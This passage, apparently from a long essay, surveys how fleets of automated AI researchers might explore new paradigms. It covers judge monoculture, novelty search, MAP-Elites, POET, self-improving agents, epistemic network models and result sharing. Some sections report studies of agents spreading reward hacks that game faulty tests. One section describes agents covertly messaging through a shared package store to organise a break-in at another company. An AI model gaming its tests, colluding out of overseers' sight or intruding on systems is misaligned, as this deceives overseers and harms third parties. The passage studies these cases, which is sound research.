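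Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have received none. Some of the rejected applicants were surely unsuitable, but something similar could happen to research proposals. Using different models instead of one would greatly reduce the number of proposals with no supporter, but many would still have none.

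Models may be worst at judging the proposals that divide opinion. Jiang and colleagues found that AI judges agreed less with average human ratings when people disagreed with each other. Experts disagree about research ideas a lot. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, one half of the reviewers matched the other half's verdict on the best and worst ideas only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The best AI judge matched the reviewers 53% of the time. Si and colleagues warned that AI judges could become more consistent than people by relying on the wrong features. Human inconsistency helps long shots, because an idea that one reviewer dislikes has a fair chance with the next.

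Asking a copy to play devil's advocate helps only partly. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a model's internal critics share its gaps because they come from the same training. They also warn that a cautious manager agent could stop a wild hypothesis before anyone develops it. They would prefer separate groups with different goals and rewards for disagreeing successfully.

A company could also test a random sample of the proposals its judges reject. Suppose they reject 900,000 proposals out of a million, and 100 of the rejected ones are good. If the company tests 10,000 of the rejected proposals, it has about a 67% chance of including at least one good one. At the earlier price of $140 for a small test, this would cost $1.4 million in computing power, or 1% of the budget of 10^26 operations. With 40,000 tests, the chance would be about 99% and the cost $5.6 million. A good proposal would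 still have to pass its test, but it could be tested even if all the judges shared the same mistaken opinion of it.

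## Can search algorithms be designed to seek out unexpected directions?

A company can make the copies' ideas more varied by giving them different instructions, papers and memories. It can also change what the search rewards. Most search programs score each attempt by how close it comes to a goal, then build on the attempts with the best scores. Open-ended search keeps producing new and varied results instead of working towards one fixed goal.

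### How a goal can get in the way

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that pursuing an ambitious goal directly can stop a search from reaching it. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips your fingers when you pull them apart. To escape, you first have to push your fingers together, which seems to make things worse. They call useful intermediate steps like this stepping stones. A program that scores attempts by their closeness to the goal will discard many stepping stones, and *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* suggests that the score becomes less informative as the goal becomes more ambitious.

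Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, said in a 2026 talk that nobody in the 1800s could have built a personal computer by enlarging the abacus (Air Street Press, *Beyond hill climbing*, 2026). They would have needed the vacuum tube, which engineers developed for a different purpose, amplifying radio signals. Stanley and Lehman make the same point about music in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Jazz and blues led to rock and roll, although nobody was trying to invent it.

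AlexNet fits this pattern only in part. Its graphics cards were developed for video games, but Fei-Fei Li's team had built ImageNet to improve image recognition. Raileanu also showed a slogan from the book that nobody ever invented a prerequisite of a major invention with that invention in mind. ImageNet suggests that this is too strong.

Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures by choosing which ones a program should vary next. According to the student paper *NOVELEAT*, Kenneth Stanley and Brian Woolley later gave a program some of these pictures as explicit goals, but the program could not evolve them again to the same level of sophistication.

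### Novelty search in a maze

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards each attempt for being unusual. It has four steps:

1. Test each candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers.
2. Measure how much this behaviour differs from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Add the candidate to the archive if the difference is large enough.
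4. Make new candidates by varying the most unusual ones, and repeat.

The novelty score of a candidate x is its average difference from its k nearest neighbours:

novelty(x) = [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)] / k

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours, and d is the difference between two behaviours. Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in a maze and defined d as the squared distance between the places where two robots stopped. Suppose k is 3. If the nearest earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away, the score is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. If they stopped 10, 12 and 14 units away, the score is about 147.

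A small neural network steered each robot. Goal-driven search rewarded robots for stopping close to the exit, while novelty search rewarded them for stopping somewhere new. Both varied the networks in the same way, and a third search chose robots at random.

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-driven search | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
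| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, some dead ends come close to the exit, and a robot has to move away from the exit before reaching it. Goal-driven search kept sending robots into the dead ends and did no better than random choice. Novelty search soon ran out of new places to stop in the dead ends, so it moved on to the rest of the maze. Its successful runs took about 35,000 attempts on average. In a separate experiment, novelty search produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those from goal-driven search.

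Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be misleading, so its results don't show how often real goals mislead. AI research has had at least one mild case of a misleading goal, when researchers judged diffusion models by how well they compressed pictures. But progress on transformers has come largely from pursuing better scores. Similarly, goal-driven search solved the medium maze every time, though it took three times as many attempts as novelty search.

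### MAP-Elites and the best of each kind

Novelty search rewards a terrible robot as much as an excellent one if they are equally unusual. Quality-diversity methods instead look for many different solutions, each good of its kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a simple example, MAP-Elites.

Suppose an engineer wants fast robots of every size. The engineer divides height and weight into ten ranges each, which gives a grid of 100 cells. A program tests some random designs and puts each in the cell for its height and weight. It then picks an occupied cell at random, makes a small change to its design, and measures the new robot's speed, height and weight. The new design takes the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. After many rounds, the grid shows the fastest robot found for each size. Some cells may stay empty because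 no such robot can exist.

A grid could protect a long shot because a new approach only has to outperform others of its own kind, rather than transformers that people have tuned for years. Even a weak approach that does so is kept as a starting point for later work.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel artificial retina. The axes of the grid were a network's connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than a search that rewarded only performance, even when the comparison covered only the best network from each run. Many of the best networks had ancestors in distant parts of the grid, which supports the idea of stepping stones. The results were preliminary, and Mouret and Clune planned to redo them.

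The method's weakness is that it needs many tests. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) tried to reduce the number in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, reasoning that the best solutions in different cells probably have a lot in common. That may be true of robots, but a radically different way to build AI might share very little with a transformer.

### POET and the walker that learned to stand

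Novelty search and MAP-Elites look for solutions to a problem that stays the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) described a program that invents problems as well in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground and repeats three operations:

- It makes new obstacle courses by randomly changing existing ones, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. The most unusual courses get priority.
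- It trains each walker on its own course.
- It regularly tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a walker if another one does better.

In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to move in a crouch. POET then created a new course with small stumps from the flat one and trained a copy of the walker on it. The copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. When POET tried it on the original flat course, it beat the crouching walker and took its place. After the same amount of computation, the upright gait scored 349 and the crouch 309. Wang and colleagues also trained the crouching walker on flat ground for another 3,000 rounds without this exchange, and it hardly changed, so the walker needed to train on a harder course to improve on the easy one.

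Wang and colleagues then took five courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on each. A score of 230 counted as success, but the best scores from direct training ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. Most of these walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling over.

Next, they tried a sequence of courses that became steadily more like the target. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but not for the harder ones. POET itself solved none of the hardest courses when walkers couldn't move between courses.

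These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because the targets were courses it had already solved. A course that POET never produced might have been easier to solve directly. The gradual sequence also received only as much computation as POET had used on the successful line of courses, even though POET was working on up to 20 courses at once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee that it will reach any particular target. *Enhanced POET* (2020) says the original version still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

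### Could open-ended search produce general AI?

Clune, who also worked on MAP-Elites and POET, proposed in *AI-GAs* (2019) that researchers build an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn by itself how to produce general AI. It would need three parts: one to search for network designs, one to search for learning rules, and one to create environments in which the systems learn. Clune contrasts this with the "manual" approach, in which people discover each component of intelligence and then have to combine them.

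The blogger dmm (2020) quotes much of Clune's reasoning in *On the essay on AI-generating algorithms*. Clune argues that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, as in computer vision, and that Darwinian evolution has already produced general intelligence from a simple process. Clune guesses that researchers would have to find fewer building blocks for an AI-generating algorithm than for an AI designed by hand. But Clune also expected the manual approach to produce better systems in the near to middle term, and thought an AI-generating algorithm would need "extraordinary amounts of computation". dmm was less sure about the computation, since better ideas might drastically reduce the amount needed.

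Clune's proposal is itself an example of a neglected direction. In 2019, Clune estimated that tens of thousands of researchers were working on the manual path and very few on AI-generating algorithms.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) go further in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who sees a series of products, such as designs or theories, and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

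- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later product T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more products always helps, so L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television that shows random static fails the first condition, because a viewer who has learned the pattern of the noise can't learn anything more. If someone keeps switching between channels with unrelated kinds of noise, it fails the second, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

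Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI must by definition do a wide range of things better than any person, and that people gain new knowledge through open-ended discovery. They conclude that a fixed collection of human data will not be enough, so the system has to create, test and refine its own explanations.

This seems right about what a superhuman AI would have to be able to do, but it doesn't follow that open-ended search is the best way to build one. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended, although it had the fixed goal of winning. It kept finding new strategies because it played against itself, so its opponent kept improving. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also show that agents with a fixed goal can have very original ideas, at least when a computer can check the result. The central idea of the zeta result did come from a stepping stone,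 an obstruction in a failed proof, but an agent with a goal recognised the obstruction's value without using a novelty score.

### Archives of programs

Older methods changed designs at random, and most random changes to a computer program break it. Language models can make sensible changes, which has made this kind of search much more practical. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps programs in an archive whose design was partly inspired by MAP-Elites. The system gives a language model some earlier programs with their scores, and the model suggests changes. The system then runs and scores the new programs and adds promising ones to the archive. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method. The archive helps AlphaEvolve avoid getting stuck, but people still have to supply the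 scoring method.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Since such proofs are practically impossible, Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. Their system starts with one agent and repeats these steps:

1. Choose an agent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few descendants have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
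2. The agent studies records of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and edits its own code.
3. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the system's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system also did better than a version without the archive, which could only modify the most recent agent. However, this was a weak comparison, because one bad change would spoil every later agent. A version that always modified the best agent so far would have been a better test of how much variety helps.

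These agents improved their tools and ways of working, but the language model inside them stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training code, which would be much closer to a search for new paradigms. They left this for future work, partly because training a new model takes a lot of computing power.

Later versions changed how the search chooses agents and what it can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. This is a sensible way to recognise stepping stones, but it requires testing the descendants first. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to improve itself.

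### Hill-climbing agents and Raileanu's recipe

Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, describe a newer research system in *The Agentic Scientist*. They say fully autonomous research agents have a limited "ideation radius" and tend towards short-sighted hill-climbing, which fits the narrowness Tang and Yang measured.

One of their own experiments shows this. Agents had to improve a program that used reinforcement learning to teach a language model mathematics. The best result raised the model's accuracy on unseen problems from 47.8% to 68.0%, but the agents achieved this by tuning settings and combining known techniques. Two agents working in parallel matched one agent's best score in less than half the time, but four brought no further improvement. Lange and colleagues suspect that larger groups concentrate on the same small improvements. This is discouraging,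 though with three runs per setting it is weak evidence about a million copies.

The system did better with a neglected idea that people had chosen for it. Error diffusion is a way to train networks without backpropagation, and its original description survives only on an archived web page from 2000. The agents extended it from two categories to many and reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, both well below what ordinary networks achieve. A conference still accepted the resulting paper after people had checked and edited it. The agents' draft had left out the original source, which the human researchers had to add.

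Raileanu sees a similar pattern in research agents generally. On open problems, they improve quickly at first and then stall, while human experts keep improving. Raileanu proposes combining three methods:

- Reinforcement learning, where researchers can measure progress.
- Divergent search, which keeps a varied population of ideas and looks for new problems.
- Training on many different research tasks, so that agents get better at discovery itself. Raileanu's team built a generator that can produce over 400 million such tasks, and training on more varied ones improved results on tasks the agents had not seen.

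This combination makes sense for long shots because divergent search could keep exploring an unpromising direction until goal-driven search could develop it into something that works. Diffusion models needed both, since the 2015 version was a new idea and the 2020 version was mostly careful improvement. But Raileanu says that search still lacks a signal for which ideas to keep, because nobody knows how to measure novelty, taste or the promise of an apparent dead end. *EurekaBench* (2026) says that agents search best when the goal is explicit and the result is easy to check, and that even a correct solution may not give any insight.

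### Who decides which differences count?

These methods all need a measure of difference, and a poor measure can ruin the search. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from their hard maze, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could wander into the empty space outside, where every stopping place counted as new but reaching it didn't help solve the maze.

The measure of novelty doesn't have to be precise. Lehman and Stanley divided the enclosed maze into 16 squares and treated robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Novelty search still solved the maze, although it needed about three times as many attempts. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, the search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots in opposite corners could count as the same, so the search discarded some that might have led to a solution.

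AI research looks more like the maze without outer walls. A copy can produce endless new networks by changing the number of layers, the order of operations or the shape of a mathematical function. A simple measure would count each as different, so a million copies could spend years on variations that nobody cares about.

*OMNI* (2023) proposes using a language model to judge what is interesting. People find it hard to define what makes something interesting, but a model trained on human writing may have picked up much of what they mean. A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), invents tasks for simulated robots. It compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive, much as researchers check the literature before publishing, and then uses a model to decide whether the new task is interesting enough to keep.

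This seems a good way to remove trivial variations, but a riskier way to decide which unfamiliar directions deserve attention. Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that AI systems have to judge new ideas largely by how well they fit existing science, so a truly new way of looking at a problem would probably score badly. If every copy uses the same judge, they will all reject the same ideas.

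The way ideas are described can limit a search as much as the judge can. Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr's study of London's 1849 cholera outbreak. Farr found more deaths on low ground and thought that bad air collected there, but the low districts were also close to the polluted Thames. He had organised his data around air, so even a perfect analysis of it could not have produced the idea of a microbe in the water. A grid of elevation against air quality would have had no cell for that idea.

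A company can reduce this problem but not solve it. It could use a model's judgement only to reject near-copies, and rely on experiments to find out which ideas are promising. It could also run several grids with axes chosen by different people, so that an idea that looks ordinary on one grid might stand out on another.

### A grid for AI paradigms

The maze experiments suggest that the axes should describe what a system does, since very different designs can behave in the same way. For AI, a company might measure four things:

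- how much data the system needs to learn a new skill
- how much it forgets when it learns something else
- how much computing power it uses per answer
- how well it copes with situations unlike its training

With ten levels for each of its four dimensions, the grid has 10,000 cells. Some empty cells would be useful clues to undiscovered methods. For example, children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, so a system that learns language from very little data is probably possible, even if no known method fills that cell.

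The cost depends mostly on the number of axes. The table uses the earlier figure of $140 for a small test with 10^20 operations and $14,000 for a test with 10^22.

| Axes | Cells | One small test per cell | 50 small tests per cell | One larger test per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | $14,000 | $700,000 | $1.4 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | $1.4 million | $70 million | $140 million |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | $140 million | $7 billion | $14 billion |

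These are minimum figures, because researchers can't aim at a particular cell and have to build a system to see where it lands. If systems landed in 10,000 cells at random, filling every cell would take about 98,000 tests on average and cost about $14 million. But most new systems would probably land close to existing ones, so the unusual cells would take far longer to fill.

The company can therefore afford four axes if it uses small tests, but a direction that only works at large scale would look like a poor example of its kind in those tests. The grid would keep it unless a system that scored better was in the same cell, but the company would have no particular reason to develop it. Fully testing the best system in every cell, at 5 × 10^23 operations each, would take fifty times the earlier budget of 10^26 operations and cost about $7 billion.

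## Should automated researchers see one another's results?

An archive can preserve a weak but unusual idea, though somebody still has to work on it. If copies can see that another direction is doing better, they may all move to it. If they can't see one another's results, they will repeat failed experiments and miss chances to combine good ideas.

### Bala and Goyal's model

In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a model of people who learn from their own experience and from their neighbours'. Zollman applied it to scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). The scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round, every scientist uses the method that seems better to them, then updates their beliefs with Bayes' rule, using their own result and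 those of the scientists they are connected to.

Researchers learn nothing about the new method by using the known one. If they all go back to the known method, they will never get new evidence that could change their minds.

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who disagree about a new treatment. Only C and D think it is probably better, so only they try it. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly badly. Each trial has a 40% chance of such a result if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. D starts with a 66% probability that it is better, which is odds of 0.66/0.34 = 1.94. After both results, the odds are 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.86, a probability of 46%.

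| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After both bad results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

All four now prefer the old treatment and have permanently abandoned the better one. The chance of two bad results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If D had not heard about C's result, D's belief would have fallen only to 56%, and D would have run another trial.

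The group can also give up on the new treatment later. Suppose every trial has a 60% chance of a good result, and a good result multiplies the odds by 3/2. The chance that bad results ever outnumber good ones by d is then (0.4/0.6)^d, or (2/3)^d. If the four researchers share everything, D is the last to give up, when the group's bad results outnumber its good ones by two. The chance of this is (2/3)² = 44%. If C and D work alone, C gives up when bad results outnumber good ones by one, and D when they do so by two, so both give up with probability 2/3 × 4/9 = 30%. Sharing therefore makes the group more likely to abandon the better treatment, even though each researcher sees more evidence. But if nobody ever shares, A and B will never learn that the treatment works.

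### Slow communities and transient diversity

Bala and Goyal imagined an infinite line of people who each see only their two neighbours' results. Under mild assumptions, such a community always settles on the better method. With the addition of a "royal family", a few people whose results everyone sees, the community sometimes settles on the worse method, because a run of bad luck in the royal family can mislead everybody.

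Zollman simulated small communities to test whether this also happens with a finite number of people. In a ring, each scientist saw the results of two neighbours. In a wheel, everyone in the ring also saw the results of one central scientist, and in a complete network everyone saw everyone's results. Rings found the better method most often and complete networks least often, but complete networks were much faster. In groups of six, disappointing results made four times as many people switch methods in the complete network as in the most reliable one.

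The slower networks benefit from transient diversity, a period in which a community pursues several approaches before settling on one. Unlucky results reach only a few people at first, so others keep testing the new method and can later correct the mistake. Stubbornness can have the same effect, because scientists with strong initial beliefs take longer to give up. But Zollman warns in a 2010 paper, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that combining stubbornness with limited information is worse than either alone, because the community then takes too long to agree.

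Philosophers often cite the long neglect of the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers as a real example, but later research on the medical literature disputes this reading. Clear historical cases may be hard to find.

### When full sharing is better

The benefit of limited communication depends heavily on the simulations' settings, as *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed by varying them. Zollman had assumed that the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time and disappeared at 52.5%.

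Larger communities also gain little from limiting communication. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the scientists chose the better method in 99.12% of runs on the complete network and 100% on the ring. But they took an average of 1,977 rounds on the ring, compared with 20 on the complete network. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that limiting communication helps only when the methods are nearly equal, the community is small and each round produces little data.

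They also discuss simulations in which scientists sometimes try the method they think is worse. When the scientists did this often, complete networks did better than rings. That is encouraging for a company with automated researchers, because it can order some of them to keep testing an unpopular direction. It would have to do so anyway, because the scientists in Bala and Goyal's model always choose what looks best and so would never start on a long shot.

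### What this means for a million copies

At first sight, a million copies are such a large community that they should share everything. But what matters is how many of them test the same direction. Suppose copies drop a direction when at least two more tests have gone badly than well, as D would, and each test of a good direction has a 60% chance of going well. If every copy runs one test, the risks are as follows:

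| Directions | Copies on each | Chance that the first round makes them drop a good direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Less than one in a billion |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 17% |

A company that searches very widely therefore has many small communities rather than one large one. The risk is probably highest for expensive tests, because a company that can afford only 200 full tests of new approaches won't test each approach a hundred times.

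The table also assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If every copy uses the same unsuitable learning rate, a thousand bad results contain little more information than one. The model keeps each method's success rate fixed, but a real research direction improves as people work on it. Diffusion models scored slightly below GANs in 2015, and repeating that comparison a thousand times would only have made everyone more certain that GANs were better. Sharing more data doesn't solve this problem, so some copies have to keep improving a direction while it is still behind.

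### Agents that follow the leader

AI agents seem to explore less when they can see one another's scores. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, summarises controlled trials by Rehaan Ahmad and colleagues in which agents that could see the scores gathered around an early leader. Maier doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how much exploration a company would lose by sharing scores.

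At the chip company NVIDIA, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (*Agora*, 2026) gave 13 AI workers a shared record of everyone's code, results and failures. The workers had to set the weights of a small language model without training it, using information from 141 existing models. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text, so lower was better. In nearly 12 days, the workers reduced it from 3.39 to 1.899. An ordinary trained model of about the same size scores around 1.0.

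The first 18 of 1,124 scored attempts produced about 98% of this improvement. Most of the follow-up work pursued a single line of research. Pairs of workers often reached exactly the same score, usually within an hour of each other.

After five days, Zhang and colleagues added a display of neglected ideas. They also told eight workers to prefer those ideas if one cluster of similar work made up more than 30% of all activity. Within two hours of restarting, one worker got the first good result from a particular part of the network, and another soon used that part to set a new record.

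This suggests that a simple instruction can draw agents away from the leader. However, the record improved only from about 1.904 to 1.899 after the change, so the crowding may have done little harm on this task. Zhang and colleagues also had no comparison group and could not separate the effect of the display from that of the new instruction.

### Shared cheats

Agents can also copy one another's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. An agent could submit a correct program and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

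Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had passed. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The same connections can also spread corrections. Three rounds after the first agents could copy the cheat, the overall share of cheaters was 30%, compared with 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings.

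Warnings worked best when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed tests the agents can't see.

These problems gave models an unusually strong temptation to cheat, because honest work could never get full marks. Models also differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But research can reward a similar mistake. If a network reaches the top of a shared record only because it can see the tokens it should be predicting, thousands of automated researchers may build on it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case, in which a shared library spread false proofs through a group of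 agents.

### What agents gain by sharing

The clearest success of sharing comes from mathematics. The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles on a flat surface and 12 in three dimensions, but nobody knows it in dimension 11. On EinsteinArena, a platform with open problems, public rankings and discussion forums, agents borrowed from one another's ideas over a series of submissions and raised the best known lower bound in that dimension from 593 to 604. By May 2026, agents on the platform had produced 12 results better than any earlier ones by people or AI.

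Rankings did not prevent progress there. It helped that a program could check every solution, so agents could safely build on a leader's work. But these results alone don't show that isolated agents would have done worse.

*Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes another community in which agents chose their own directions and built a shared literature without a central coordinator. The agents found new arrangements of 604 spheres in dimension 11 and new results on four other problems. They also wrote theorems explaining why their constructions worked, which give later agents more to build on than a score would.

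In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) had agents look for better ways to prompt a language model on 500 mathematics problems. One simulated laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row and could consult its earlier ones. The model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%, a relative gain of 11.4%. When several laboratories worked in parallel and shared papers, accuracy reached about 80%, a relative gain of 13.7%. They made progress faster but used more computing power to do so. The models were old and the task was to find better prompts, so this is weak evidence about paradigm jumps.

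*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) provides a stronger comparison. Its agents form teams around promising hypotheses, criticise proposals before testing them, and share both successes and failures so that others don't repeat the same experiments. On a task about training a small language model, they reached a target score 1.9 times as fast as a single-agent system. Starting from a strong solution, they found seven further improvements, while the single agent found none. Both systems had the same experimental budget. The teams had other advantages too, so sharing failures may explain only part of the difference.

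Sharing can improve results while reducing variety. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that trained language models and exchanged both ideas and models. From hour 21, every new best model was either a merger of several agents' work or a further-trained version of such a merger. After hour 84, 28 of the 32 models the agents tested descended from training by all four agents. This helps refinement because the gains add up, but it also mostly merges four lines of work into one, which is a drawback in a search among long shots.

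### Isolated groups that share late

A company could keep groups apart at first and let them compare results later. Suppose twenty researchers are split into five groups of four, and the members of each group have the same beliefs as A, B, C and D. If all twenty share every result from the start, they have about a 26% chance of abandoning the better treatment. If they share only within their own groups, each group has a 44% chance of abandoning it, but the chance that all five do is 0.44^5, or about 2%. One group that persists can eventually gather enough evidence to convince the rest.

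OpenAI used a version of this approach for the Navier–Stokes proof. It encouraged groups to try different methods and later passed the most useful findings between them. The main drawback is repeated work, which a company can reduce by giving each group a different direction.

Isolation is also hard to maintain. Agora's workers had no shared files, but some could see which programs others were running on the same machine, and they used this to choose their own experiments. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a more serious case from July 2026. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages, and they used those messages to organise a break-in at another company.

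### Sharing failures but not rankings

Another option is to tell copies which experiments have failed, but not which research direction has the best results so far. They would avoid repeating some of those failures and have less reason to all pursue the same direction.

*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that comes close to hiding the rankings. Its agents write fast, low-level programs for GPUs and compete on a public leaderboard, but they never see their official scores or ranks. Each run can consult only its own archive. The human operators see the standings and use them to decide how much computing power each problem gets. A company could do the same with long shots, as long as managers didn't take resources from every direction that was behind.

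But a list of failures can mislead copies as badly as a ranking. Maier reports that Ahmad and colleagues' agents wrote 552 summaries of null results, and 68% of these treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. In DeepScientist, about 60% of the failures that experts examined came from mistakes in the code. If copies believe a report that "this doesn't work", one bug can end work on a good direction, just as two unlucky trials did in Zollman's example.

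The record should therefore include what a copy tested, at what scale, with which settings, and whether another copy has checked the code. A later copy could then try again if the first test was poor. But agents copied even rejected cheats, so it may be safer to describe a cheat in words and leave out the working code, although Vaid didn't test this.

A reviewer can also check work before others see it. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system in which a paper enters the shared archive only after a reviewer agent accepts it. This should keep out some mistakes, but a reviewer that tends to reject unfamiliar ideas could hide the results that a search for long shots needs.

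### Competing grant-holders

Asaria and colleagues propose to organise agents more like human scientists. Some agents act as principal investigators, who keep their own memories and reputations and belong to laboratories. A human, called the mayor, announces a broad topic and a budget, and the investigators decide whether to apply. Three AI judges separately assess whether the method is sound, whether the work is worth its cost and whether it is a bold bet worth taking. The winners each get computing power and direct around a hundred agents.

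Results spread through occasional conferences, so laboratories have time to test different approaches before they learn who is ahead. Some investigators are sceptics, who compete for grants to repeat or refute others' work and never exchange messages with the agents they are checking.

Asaria and colleagues have run this system with about ten thousand agents. When the mayor asked for better ways to train language models, one laboratory reported that it had reached the same quality with about 30% less computing power by building a large model out of a smaller trained one. Other laboratories tested the claim without communicating, and they did not all agree. That disagreement is useful because if the laboratories had shared everything at once, they might have accepted the first result.

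The system didn't produce much variety in this case. The mayor had suggested no particular method, but the laboratories read the literature and converged on the same idea, a refinement rather than a new paradigm. The judge of boldness also scored proposals about twelve points lower out of 100 than the other two judges did. Either the agents made few bold proposals or the judge was too strict, and Asaria and colleagues don't yet know which.

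They have not compared their system with an unorganised group with the same computing power. They cite a small experiment in which a network of 16 agents with investigators, reviewers and reputations produced findings that were better and more novel than those of independent agents on the same budget. For a search among long shots, it would also help to compare how many different directions are still active after each conference.

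## Which parts of building a new paradigm cannot be done in parallel?

Some steps have to wait for others, however well copies share their results. An experiment has to finish before anyone can interpret it, and a learning rule has to be found before anyone can improve it. A project's serial depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Extra copies increase parallel breadth, the number of directions pursued at the same time, but they don't reduce serial depth.

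### Amdahl's law

Computer designers met this problem in the 1960s, when Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers out of many processors. About 40% of instructions were for housekeeping, such as managing data, and this work seemed to have to be done in sequence. He thought engineers might cut that share by half, but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a computer with many processors to five to seven times the speed of one with a single processor.

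Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the argument as a formula. If s is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence and N is the number of workers, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 workers are 9.2 times as fast, and a million are just under ten times as fast.

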